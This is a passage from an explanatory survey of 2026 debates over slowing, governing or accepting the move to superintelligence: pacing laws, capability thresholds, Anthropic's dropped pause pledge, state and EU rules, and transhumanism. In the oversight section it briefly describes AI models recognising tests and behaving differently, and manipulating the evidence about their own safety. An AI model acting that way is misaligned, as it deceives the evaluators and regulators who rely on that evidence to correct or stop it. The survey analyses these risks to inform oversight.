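1. **Risk assessment.** Companies would assess the risks when they start to train a frontier model and when they start to use it internally, as well as before they release it. They would also disclose serious incidents.
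2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models. Officials could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would have to give them roughly the access that employees have.
4. **A speed limit on recursive self-improvement.** A company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before it used a significantly more capable frontier model to improve later ones. An agency could lengthen the wait substantially.
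5. **Pacing the frontier.** The law would either cap the computing power that companies spend on increasing capabilities, or block models that reach a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety and security. Amodei prefers the thresholds.

The waiting period would slow a company even if nobody found a problem, whereas the first three principles would slow it only if someone found one or the paperwork took time. Amodei's reason for the waiting period is that recursive self-improvement is a matter of degree. Companies have used AI for years to write code that filters training data, for example, and he does not object to that. He thinks it would be dangerous to let models build their successors without human involvement or understanding, which may soon be possible. A waiting period gives people time to examine each new model before it contributes to the next.

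Anthropic is trying a shorter delay. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making later models more capable. It has also postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of development, from November to January so that it can improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the numbers that training produces, from theft. If the improvements are not good enough by January, Anthropic will wait longer. Dozens of technical staff have moved to safety and related work, and more than 100 others are to follow, according to Mynavi News.

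| Measure | What it slows | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's postponement of at least six weeks | One large pretraining run | Smaller research projects, product releases, all work at other companies |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Research that uses the new model to make later models more capable | The same research with older models; safety and security work with the new one |
| Proposed legal wait of 60 to 90 days | The same use of new models at every American frontier company | Sales of the new model, research with older models, safety work under narrow exceptions |
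| Proposed capability thresholds | Models whose safeguards lag behind their abilities | Any development whose safeguards officials accept |

### How much a waiting period changes the pace

Suppose a company takes four months, or about 122 days, to get from one generation of models to the next, and so produces three generations a year. A 14-day wait that stopped all work toward the next generation would lengthen the cycle to 136 days and cut the pace by about 10%, to about 2.7 generations a year. A 90-day wait of the same kind would lengthen the cycle to 212 days and cut the pace by just over 40%, to about 1.7 generations a year.

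The actual effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with the previous model. If they worked half as fast without the new one, they would still do seven days' work during the 14-day wait and 45 days' work during the 90-day wait. The cycle would last 129 or 167 days, giving about 2.8 or 2.2 generations a year.

A fixed waiting period slows a company more as recursive self-improvement speeds up development. If AI shortened the cycle from four months to two, the same 90-day wait, with all other work stopped, would cut the pace from six generations a year to about 2.4.

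The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, has modelled Amodei's measures in more detail. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports the median estimates, which have wide uncertainty. A legal wait of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day wait, if the company kept to it as AI research became automated, would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. The estimate for the legal wait is based on the assumption that the rule applies to every small improvement, which Lifland calls generous. Amodei's version covers only models with significantly greater capabilities, so a company might escape it by improving its models in many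 small steps.

Lifland's group estimates that the six-week postponement delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland himself thinks this is slightly too low. Research continues in the meantime, so the postponed run can start with better methods. Amodei calls six weeks "substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both could be right, since a company can fall behind its competitors in six weeks even if the postponement hardly changes when the industry as a whole reaches dangerous capabilities.

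### OpenAI's limit relative to humans

A few hours after Amodei's second essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a different proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Amodei worries mainly about misaligned or misused models, but Altman and Brockman argue that people could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system if it far exceeded their understanding. The limit could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

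Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before crossing each in a series of capability thresholds. At the first threshold, the main test would be whether people could reliably monitor what a model was doing. OpenAI says it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its own future, and it asks its rivals to make the same commitment.

OpenAI would set the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of ten is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options, so a lower number is better. OpenAI plans to publish its own figures over time. According to UA.News, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had called for shared measures of progress a week earlier, acknowledges that laboratories calculate perplexity differently.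 Language models also already predict text better than people do, so perplexity is a poor measure of how far a model exceeds people at planning or persuasion. A developer can also use later training to make a model much better at acting on its own while hardly changing how well it predicts text. OpenAI partly accepts these limits, since it would use perplexity alongside other evaluations.

OpenAI also does not explain who would enforce the proposal, what role governments would have, or what would happen to a company that crossed a threshold early. Altman calls the proposal a high-level idea whose details will matter a lot. OpenAI has a commercial reason to want common rules. It says that its September pause came at a "real competitive cost" and that it does not know whether its rivals follow comparable standards.

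### Would a year or two be enough?

Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two spent on alignment research could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years. He does not expect researchers to learn within a year or two how to align superintelligence with high confidence, even with AI speeding up their work. The American lead over China is much shorter than the slowdown he wants, so he concludes that the United States would probably need an international agreement.

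Amodei's numbers support part of this conclusion. He says American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, which is less than the year or two he wants to gain. He hopes export controls on chips will keep China from catching up, and he also favours coordination with China. But his plan depends on one of these working, even if alignment is as manageable as he expects.

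The AI Futures Project would begin with an immediate pause in AI research and development, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious. The American government would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. In the group's view, the deal could follow its own proposal, called Plan A, or the MIRI researchers' draft agreement, which it calls Plan S. Plan B applies only if negotiations fail and the Chinese leadership seems determined to race regardless. American companies would then resume development as slowly as they could without losing to China, while the United States tried to slow China down.

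Amodei could reply that the pause would use up part of the American lead before anyone knew whether China would negotiate. If China used those months to catch up, the United States could not slow down as much under Plan B. The AI Futures Project accepts this risk because it thinks the slower domestic route would probably not provide enough time anyway. The two sides therefore disagree mostly about how hard alignment is, and only partly about China.

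They also differ on how to slow companies down. Amodei favours safety thresholds, while Lifland's group prefers a cap on the computing power used for AI research. Officials can measure computing power fairly directly. With safety thresholds, they would have to judge whether a model's safeguards matched its abilities, and Lifland thinks the science of risk assessment is too immature to avoid disputes over those judgements. A cap would still restrict companies less as algorithms improved.

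Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, wants Amodei to separate his claim that a pause is infeasible from his claim that it is undesirable. Amodei has not said whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant country and company joined. If he would not, his objection cannot be that authoritarian states would get ahead, and it must depend much more on his belief that companies can build AI safely. Mowshowitz finds no explanation in the essay of why Amodei believes this, or of how he would discover that he was wrong in time to stop.

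Supporters of a ban object to the whole approach. Greg Casar, a sponsor of the American bill, responded on the day the essay was published that laws are better than blog posts, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Amodei's fifth principle could have an effect similar to a ban if regulators set demanding thresholds and no company met them. That effect would depend on the regulators' standards, whereas Casar wants Congress to write a ban into law.

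### Commercial self-interest

Other critics doubt Amodei's motives, or think they do not matter because his company's incentives are wrong. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, welcomes his admission that competition makes the dangers worse, but points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's share sale. Karpf also rejects Amodei's comparison between embedded evaluators and bank supervisors, because supervisors can rely on serious government penalties. That objection is strong against the voluntary scheme in the September essay but weaker against the second essay, in which Amodei asks for legal powers to block training and releases.

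Trent thinks slowing the frontier would protect the companies already there. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, similarly accused Anthropic in 2025 of regulatory capture, in which a company shapes its industry's rules for its own benefit. According to UA.News, the economist Alex Tabarrok replies that real capture usually happens slowly and out of public view, whereas people are debating AI regulation in public and mostly distrust the industry. Amodei's proposals also include measures that a company seeking protection would not obviously want. States could pass stricter laws than Congress, and companies that followed the rules would still be liable for harm caused by carelessness. A waiting period for the most capable models would hold back the leading company more than one that was catching up.

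Tech Trenches has a more specific complaint about the six-week postponement. Anthropic had already told investors, in a filing of 26 October, that it had delayed a pretraining run by more than a month, and after the listing it presented much the same delay as safety leadership. Outsiders never saw the original schedule, and Anthropic itself decides when its safeguards are good enough and which research counts as safety work during the 14-day wait. Tech Trenches accepts that some delay probably took place, because false statements in such a filing carry legal risk. Anthropic has also made larger sacrifices. Amodei says that it held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably lost a good part of a several-month lead.

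Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day the essay came out, but index funds also had to buy them that day. Nobody can tell how much of the rise came from the announcement, so the share price doesn't establish the motive.

Embedded evaluators could check the dates and the 14-day rule if they had full access. Anthropic has begun to work with some. Mowshowitz says the companies have not provided all the access they promised, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property. Until they do, outsiders will have to rely on the companies' word for much of the slowdown.

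## Governing the transition while development continues

Supporters of governance expect companies to keep building more capable systems, and they work on the laws, institutions and technologies that should be in place when those systems arrive. Some doubt that anyone could enforce a long delay. Others think that a delay, or even a solution to alignment, would leave most of the work undone, because people would still have to decide who controls the systems, who shares the wealth, and what they owe to any systems that can suffer.

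### Which way policy should move

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, ask what governments, companies and other groups should want if superintelligence arrives this century. They do not argue that it will, or choose between political ideologies. A socialist and a libertarian disagree about how much states should care about economic equality, but both can ask whether superintelligence is a reason to care about it more than they do now. The paper treats the weight someone should give an aim during the transition as a function of the weight she gives it today. The simplest function adds the same amount to everyone's current weight. Bostrom and colleagues call this a "vector field" approach, after the mathematical term for a set of arrows that show a direction of movement at every point.

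They arrange the resulting aims, or desiderata, under four headings.

- **Efficiency** is about increasing the total benefit and not destroying it. One demand is *conditional stabilisation*. If superintelligence led to a cheap device that could destroy humanity, someone would need the means to prevent the catastrophe in time, perhaps through intensive global surveillance or by suppressing the dangerous knowledge.
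- **Allocation** is about who gets the wealth and power. Bostrom and colleagues want everyone exposed to the risk to share in the benefit, including a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI.
- **Population** is about the creation of new beings, especially digital minds. Societies should coordinate these decisions, because a digital person with a vote could make thousands of copies of herself that would vote the same way. A democracy would have to deny some persons an equal vote, restrict copying, or let whoever could afford the most copies win.
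- **Process** is about how people make the decisions. They should be able to impose global rules much faster than countries now negotiate treaties. Failing that, they should be able to slow development until their institutions can keep up, which means that governing the transition may itself require pacing.

Sharing the benefits of the transition could be cheap. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that if the world economy grew to 50 to 75 times its 2017 size, or about six doublings, 5% of its output could pay everyone $40,000 a year. They care more about guaranteeing a small minimum of generosity than about raising the average, because for an extremely rich state, the difference between giving nothing and giving 0.1% of its income would matter far more than the difference between giving 1% and 10%.

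They leave concrete proposals to further research, because a government, a company and a research funder have different powers and face different constraints. More fundamentally, the list is not a programme because some of its aims conflict. Stabilisation may require someone powerful enough to police the world, but one of the aims under allocation is to limit the concentration of power. Faster progress would let more people alive today enjoy the benefits, but caution takes time. Two governments could accept every item and still disagree about surveillance, since the method does not show how much of one aim to give up for another.

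### A century of progress in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect AI to accelerate technology so much that people will face many dangerous decisions besides alignment in quick succession. They therefore reject the common view that everything depends on alignment.

The argument begins with the rapid growth in the supply of AI labour. The cost of running a model of a given ability has been falling about tenfold a year, and the computing power available to run models has been growing about 2.5-fold. Together, these trends would increase the number of equally capable AI researchers that companies could run about 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by about 4%. The difference hardly matters while AI does little research, but once AI does as much as people, total research effort would grow at close to the AI rate.

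Research progress grows more slowly than research effort because researchers find the easy discoveries first and people working in parallel get in one another's way. After allowing for both effects, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that a century of progress in a decade would require research effort to grow about 600-fold, or nearly double every year. In their conservative scenario, where training runs have stopped growing and AI does not accelerate its own improvement, research effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade. They raise the requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment, but the growth in the conservative scenario is still a thousand times larger.

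That is a wide margin, but the forecast starts only when AI can do almost all the thinking that research requires, which MacAskill and Moorhouse consider likely within two decades. It is unclear whether more thought can make up for slow experiments as easily as their adjustment implies. More AIs cannot shorten a trial that has to follow patients for five years. They reply that mathematics and computer science need few experiments, and that fast progress there would raise the average. However, a century of progress in mathematics and software would create different problems from a century of progress in weapons and medicine. The acceleration that METR found at Anthropic was about twofold, still far from tenfold, and was in one favourable field.

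To show why speed would matter, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening in ten years. In their scenario, the Manhattan Project begins in October 1926, and the United States bombs Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier. People would not think any faster, so the change would be like living through the original century while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

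AI takeover is one of the challenges on their list, but many of the others would remain even if every AI obeyed its owner. Terrorists could engineer deadlier viruses. An army could store one lethal, insect-sized drone for every person on Earth in a single large aircraft hangar. A dictator with automated soldiers and officials would no longer need the cooperation of people who might refuse orders. Solving alignment could make the last danger worse, because automated soldiers are useful to a dictator only if they are loyal.

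Other challenges would arise where no rules exist yet. The first country or company to exploit resources in space could gain a permanent advantage. Companies might train digital minds to deny having feelings, whether or not the minds have any. Persuasive AI could spread falsehoods, or make people so suspicious that they ignore good advice.

### Why some preparation cannot wait

If developers succeed in aligning superintelligence, they could ask it to solve these problems. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this for some of them. They see little point in searching by hand for drugs that AI will soon find more quickly, and limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology, which they expect to arrive late.

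Other problems will arise before superintelligence can help. A group might use less capable AI to seize control of a country, and any superintelligence built there later would work for that group. Some solutions also take years, whatever tools people have, because governments must negotiate treaties and officials serve fixed terms.

Some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will develop superintelligence first. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's resources to a 20% chance of controlling everything. Once one of them had superintelligence, it would have little reason to share, so the bargain would have to remain binding afterwards. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that such commitments are very hard to make credible.

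Early work can also affect who gets help from superintelligence and what kind of help they get. An AI adviser that flatters politicians would lead to different decisions from one that challenges them. MacAskill and Moorhouse want governments to remove the rules that keep civil servants from using the best models, and to spread data centres and chip production across democratic countries. They also suggest agreeing in advance on a signal that the intelligence explosion has begun, such as AI doing half the work of machine-learning researchers. Without one, people might see a series of modest advances and never decide it was time to act.

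They also favour slowing the period of fastest change, but one of their methods conflicts with pacing as Amodei describes it. They suggest accelerating work on algorithms now, so that less room remains for a sudden jump later. This would spread the change over more years and give people useful AI advisers earlier, but it would also bring the first dangerous systems sooner. The trade is good only if people would learn more from a longer period with capable AI than from extra time before it arrives.

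### Speeding up protective technologies

Another option is to change the order in which technologies arrive. Differential technological development, a term Bostrom introduced in 2002, means speeding up the development of protective technologies relative to dangerous ones.

Suppose terrorists will be able to engineer a pandemic virus in four years, but a worldwide network to detect new viruses will take six years to build. If all this work went twice as fast, terrorists could make the virus in two years and the network would be ready in three, so the world would be exposed for one year instead of two. If only the work on the network went twice as fast, it would be ready a year before terrorists could make the virus.

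MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend protecting against engineered pandemics with indoor far-ultraviolet lighting, stockpiles of advanced protective equipment, and systems that track new pathogens. Similarly, they argue that AI companies have considerable choice about which products to build first, so they could prioritize tools that check arguments, forecast events or help rivals negotiate.

A government or charity can pay for much defensive technology without asking any rival to stop developing AI, and better detection of viruses would be useful even if superintelligence never came. But many defensive technologies can also be used to cause harm. Surveillance that finds bioterrorists can also find dissidents, and an AI that finds software flaws to repair them can also find them for attackers. General-purpose models make defence harder to separate from attack, because one training run can improve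 both. Whether attackers or defenders gain more may then depend on practical matters, such as whether hospitals install security updates before criminals exploit the flaws.

### How capability thresholds work

A capability threshold is a measured level of ability that triggers a safeguard, a review or a halt. Companies and regulators can therefore agree on a response without agreeing on when the ability will appear. According to Williams and Freund (*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*), Anthropic published the first safety framework based on such thresholds in September 2023, and 11 other companies have followed.

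Under the original policy, Anthropic would test whether a model had reached a defined level of ability and, if it had, apply the safeguards for that level. If the company could not put those safeguards in place before its models reached the level, it would pause development and deployment.

The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still uses capability thresholds. One covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons. Safeguards for these models include software that blocks dangerous requests, rewards for outsiders who find ways around it, and security against theft of the model's weights. Another threshold, for automated research, covers models that could produce two years of AI progress in one year, measured at the average pace of 2018 to 2024.

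These definitions leave a lot to judgement. Testers cannot let amateurs build a real biological weapon to see how much a model helps, so they rely on indirect evidence. The company also has a reason to decide that its model falls just short of a threshold, because crossing one can require expensive safeguards or a pause. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic gave this incentive as one justification for rewriting its policy.

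### Anthropic drops its pause pledge

Anthropic removed the commitment to pause on 24 February 2026. Its main argument was that one company's restraint might not make the world safer. If a careful developer stopped while others continued, it argued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Firstpost reported that Anthropic, in a statement to Business Insider, cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

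The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic kept its protections against chemical and biological misuse. The old policy also required security strong enough to stop state-backed thieves for more capable models, but the new one makes this a recommendation. In return, Anthropic promised a public list of nonbinding safety goals and a report on its models' risks every three to six months. The reports also cover unreleased models if Anthropic decides they pose significant extra risks.

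The old pledge was weaker than many people thought, because from the second version onward a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent protections. Williams and Freund had already considered a pause unlikely, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, also appreciates the honesty but thinks Anthropic now relies on arguments that Anthropic itself finds reasonable.

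A public pause would have shown that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and it might have pushed governments to act. Williams and Freund do not expect the same reaction to a report in which the company admits an unacceptable risk but justifies releasing the model.

Anthropic used to begin with strong safeguards that it could weaken if rivals did not match them. It now begins with weaker ones, which it will strengthen if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. If every company followed the new rule, each could wait for the others, even if all of them would prefer strong safeguards. An authority with power over every company could solve this problem, and Anthropic agrees that outside bodies should probably judge the safety arguments of all frontier developers. Meanwhile, a company can keep changing a voluntary policy, and Anthropic had revised this one four more times by July.

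### What the law can compel

Legislators have made parts of the company frameworks compulsory. Williams and Freund describe the frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act.

The American state laws mostly require disclosure. Amodei explains in *Policy on the AI Exponential* why Anthropic supported this approach. In 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly how the risks would appear or how best to test for them, so detailed rules might have created pointless paperwork and missed the worst dangers. Disclosure was supposed to produce the evidence for better laws. By 2026 he thought that evidence existed, and he wanted an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to keep unsafe models off the market.

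| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | The European Commission has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 | Documents, access for evaluators, measures to reduce risk, and withdrawal of a model from the European market; fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | A published safety framework, compliance with it, incident reports, and regular summaries of catastrophic risk; fines of up to $1 million per violation |
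| New York's RAISE Act | Main duties begin on 1 January 2027 | Published safety plans and incident reports, with fines for violations |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Passed in early 2026, according to Amodei | Disclosure; Amodei groups it with the other transparency laws |
| White House Accord | Six companies signed it on 29 September 2026 | Nothing |

The European Union has the strongest regulatory powers. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Act's strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which are presumed to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. But the rules mainly cover models that companies place on the European market, so a developer that lost access to European customers could still continue its research elsewhere.

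California can fine large developers that break their own safety frameworks, but a developer may rewrite its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. A company could therefore drop a promise to pause, as Anthropic did, without breaking this law. The fines are also small. The main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, and a $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of that.

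Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord with President Trump. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. NDTV Profit reported that Trump called the accord morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court.

### Can people oversee something much more capable?

All these arrangements require a person or institution that can judge whether an AI system is safe. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of government have always assumed a rough similarity between the minds of the governors and the governed, which superintelligence would remove.

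Rost tests this on an imagined superintelligence with limited official authority, for instance to check whether countries are keeping a treaty. In this scenario, the system is trying to do its job, and the constitution lets people suspend or replace it. Rost judges the arrangement by six conditions that political theorists and AI safety researchers commonly set: legitimacy, accountability, openness to correction, freedom from domination, limits on its mandate, and resilience when something fails. Rost finds that the arrangement has structural failures on four of them.

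Better design might repair two of the failures. Independent reviewers could enforce the limits on the system's mandate, and several AI systems could check one another so that no single failure caused a total collapse. The other two failures are harder to repair. Citizens could not judge whether decisions were legitimate if they could not follow the reasons for them, even if they could inspect every calculation. The system would also still dominate them if they had a legal right to overrule it but no practical way to do so.

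A central bank shows how oversight of experts normally works. Legislators may not understand all of its economic models, but they can see whether it has met its inflation target, question its governor and appoint someone else. If one check is weak, the others can compensate. Rost argues that every check on a superintelligence would depend on the same human ability to judge its performance, so the checks would fail together.

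Critics could object that Rost's conditions come from theories about human government, so a system defined as beyond human understanding was bound to fail them. Rost replies that the conditions give mixed results for existing institutions, and that central banks, for example, largely satisfy accountability. This reply shows that the conditions do not exclude every institution, but it is less convincing about legitimacy, where the failure follows almost directly from how Rost describes the system. The argument about practical control is stronger because it does not depend on any particular theory of democracy.

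Rost's example is an AI that governs people, whereas the laws in force apply to companies that build AI. The directors of those companies are human, and courts can fine or imprison them. A regulator does not have to understand a superintelligence to refuse a company permission to build one. Supporters of governance can therefore accept much of Rost's argument and conclude that rules must constrain developers before a superintelligence is built, while human institutions still work as intended.

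Acting early makes the problem easier but does not remove it. Officials would have to base their decisions on tests of weaker models, and a capable model may recognise a test and behave differently. Anthropic warns that once AI can automate research, it might produce much of the evidence about its own safety and be able to manipulate that evidence. The company's board, its auditor and the regulator could then all approve a model based on the same misleading analysis, so their three approvals would provide little more protection than one.

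A dangerous model might also do harm before it reaches the market. A company could use it internally to design the next model, which is why Amodei wants rules that apply before release. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report on the catastrophic risks of internal use but gives officials no power to stop that use. The European Commission can remove a model from the market but has no clear power to halt a training run in another country.

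## Accepting the transition

People accept the transition for four reasons. Some think nobody can prevent it, so governments should adapt. Some want companies to build superintelligence soon because they expect enormous benefits. Others hope humans will enhance themselves or merge with the machines, and a few think machines may rightly inherit the future even if humanity ends. These views need separate arguments, since someone can believe the transition is unstoppable and dread it, or want machines to inherit the future and still reject the machines that companies are building now.

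### Resignation

The founders of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, hold a strong form of technological determinism, the view that human choices hardly affect which technologies people develop. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, compare humanity to a stream flowing into a valley. Barriers can delay the water but cannot keep it from the valley floor. (Matthew Barnett of Mechanize is not the Barnett who works at MIRI.)

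Part of their evidence is that inventors often make the same discovery independently. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France found the same way to smelt aluminium in 1886. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed patent papers for almost identical telephone designs on the same day. Isolated societies also converge. The Aztecs and the Spanish had developed separately for more than 10,000 years when they met in 1519, yet both had irrigation, street grids, currency, bureaucracies and standing armies.

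Simultaneous discovery shows that no single inventor is indispensable. If Hall had given up, Héroult would still have found the process. But simultaneous discovery does not show what would have happened if both countries had banned the research and checked that nobody was doing it. The Aztec comparison also shows how much timing can vary. The Aztecs had no steel or guns when the Spanish arrived, though people in Eurasia had been working iron for more than two thousand years. Even if every society would eventually develop the same technologies, a delay of centuries would matter a great deal to everyone who lived during it.

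Barnett and colleagues conclude that nobody can permanently suppress a technology that offers quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages. They argue that the United States could nearly abandon nuclear power, an apparent counterexample, because coal, oil and gas were good substitutes. Strong encryption had no substitute, and American attempts to restrict it in the 1990s collapsed within five years. They accept that human cloning is a genuine exception, but say it would take decades to give anyone a competitive advantage and has been feasible for only about a generation.

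Nuclear weapons are a good test of this rule, and the result is mixed. Barnett and colleagues stress that many countries built them despite international opposition. But President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, and only nine do today. South Africa built six and dismantled them. Many countries that could build nuclear weapons have chosen not to, though some rely on a nuclear-armed ally. This record is a problem for determinism, but it offers little reassurance to supporters of a ban who think that even one superintelligence could be fatal.

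In *From Slaves to Synths?*, Chesterman (2026) cites the bans on biological weapons, chemical weapons and cloning as positive examples of red lines. The record on biological weapons is not entirely reassuring, because the Soviet Union secretly ran a large programme after joining the 1972 convention against them. Armies also had less reason to want these weapons, which are hard to control on a battlefield.

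Barnett and colleagues' rule assumes that whoever builds superintelligence can use it. A government that expected to lose control of the system would gain nothing by building it first. The pressure to compete therefore depends on how dangerous governments and companies think superintelligence is, and they may underestimate the danger.

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on how machines learn from rewards, also thinks succession is inevitable. He gave four reasons in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel: no government or organisation represents a consensus about how to run the world, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, they will not stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. Patel agreed with all four, but the first is weaker than it looks, because governments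 can agree on one prohibition without sharing a view of the world. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere in 1963 although they agreed on very little else.

Some supporters of rapid development complain that restraint works too well. In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), the economist Robin Hanson blames fear for holding back nuclear energy and genetic engineering, and thinks people would otherwise have flying cars. If he is right, societies can forgo very useful technologies for decades.

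Barnett and colleagues also accept that governments may be able to delay or regulate a technology. A determinist can therefore support slowing it down, since a few years of preparation could be valuable even if the outcome stayed the same. *Technocalvinism*, Drago's reply to their essay, argues that people can also influence which technologies arrive first. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) treats prominent debates about AI's future as philosophical disagreements about technological change rather than objective ones about material facts. That seems right for the strongest form of determinism, because its supporters can describe any successful restriction as a delay that has not ended yet.

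### Welcoming the benefits

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* in October 2023. He argues that technology drives growth and that free markets develop it best. He also argues that slowing AI will lead to deaths that AI could have prevented, and he calls such deaths a form of murder. The ideas he lists as enemies include existential risk and the precautionary principle, under which regulators restrict a technology while its safety is in doubt.

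Andreessen names the pseudonymous founders of effective accelerationism (e/acc), an online movement that began in 2022, among his inspirations. One founder, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, argues that matter with a steady supply of energy tends to organise itself into forms that capture and use more energy. He says life, markets and AI are all products of this process, so people should speed it up. The conclusion doesn't follow even if the physics is right, because a forest fire also releases energy quickly and that is no reason to start one.

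Andreessen expects AI to make people richer and more capable. The founders of e/acc wrote that they had no particular allegiance to biological life, which brings them closer to the supporters of succession. Two accelerationists could therefore oppose the same regulation but disagree about whether human extinction would be a disaster.

Barnett and colleagues want to automate all jobs sooner rather than later. They expect material abundance, cures that greatly lengthen billions of lives, and perhaps an end to chronic pain. A self-described technological determinist, writing in *Water Above the Ocean*, complains that their essay covers these benefits in a paragraph and a half of possibilities, without evidence. The missing evidence matters because Barnett and colleagues admit that delay may be possible, so they need the benefits to justify hurrying. They also have a commercial interest in this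 conclusion, and their essay ends by inviting software engineers to join their company.

Many supporters of delay want the same benefits as those who would proceed quickly, but later and from a safer system. Waiting does harm, because earlier cures might have saved people who will die in the meantime, but a benefit that lasts for centuries loses little of its value if it starts ten years late. Supporters of hurrying therefore need to show that the risk is small or that more time would hardly reduce it.

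Andreessen and Hanson think the risk is small. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), Andreessen dismissed the fear that AI will acquire its own motives, arguing that people build, own and control it. Hanson argued that innovation consists mostly of small gains, that developers test and monitor AI agents closely, and that nobody has a concrete reason to expect those agents to suddenly become murderous. The break-in at Hugging Face is evidence against their view, though Hanson could say that tests exist to catch such failures.

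Hanson also wrote in 2023 that AIs were at least decades from replacing people in most of today's job tasks. That forecast looks less secure now that METR attributes much of the acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI. But his more important point, that change would be gradual enough for people to correct mistakes, could still hold if AI does much of the research.

### Joining the machines

*Bioethics and Transhumanism* (Porter 2017) defines transhumanism as a movement that advocates using technology to radically transform the human organism, with the goal of becoming "posthuman". Its best-known forecaster is the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who predicts human-level AI by 2029 and the Singularity in 2045. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and its 2024 sequel, he expects microscopic robots in the brain to connect people's minds to computers, so that most of their thinking would eventually take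 place outside their skulls. Because humans would then be part of the superintelligence, Kurzweil does not expect them to compete with it.

The biological part of a merged human-machine mind could limit its speed. If the mind still did a tenth of its thinking with neurons, Amdahl's law implies that it could work at most ten times as fast as before the merger, however fast its artificial parts were. A mind with no biological part would not have this limit. People who merged with machines would then have to keep replacing more of their brains or accept falling behind other minds.

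Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, was willing to replace the whole brain. In the scenario that Platt describes in *Superhumanism* (1995), a robot surgeon removes a conscious patient's brain in slices and simulates every neuron in each one. Eventually the skull is empty and the patient's mind runs on a machine.

As early as high school, Moravec asked a fellow student to imagine replacing a person's neurons one at a time with artificial parts that did the same job. The person would behave normally throughout, and there would be no obvious moment at which she stopped being human. But a gradual change can still be a large one, just as a man can become bald even though nobody can say which lost hair made the difference. Normal behaviour also would not prove that the machine had experiences or was the same person. If a surgeon copied the brain without destroying it, the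 patient would presumably expect to wake up in her own body.

Timing is a more practical problem. Neuralink implanted a device in its first human patient in January 2024, and he used it to move a computer cursor. That is valuable for a paralysed person, but it is far from merging with a computer. Doctors must test each new implant on living people, often for years, whereas AI companies can copy and change a model within days. Unless governments hold AI back, as Yudkowsky and Soares propose, machines will probably reach superintelligence first.

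Sutton regards human enhancement as a stage before AIs succeed humans. Turing Post quotes him as saying in 2023 that "technologically enhanced humans and then AIs would be our successors", and that this need not be bad in any way.

### Machines as heirs

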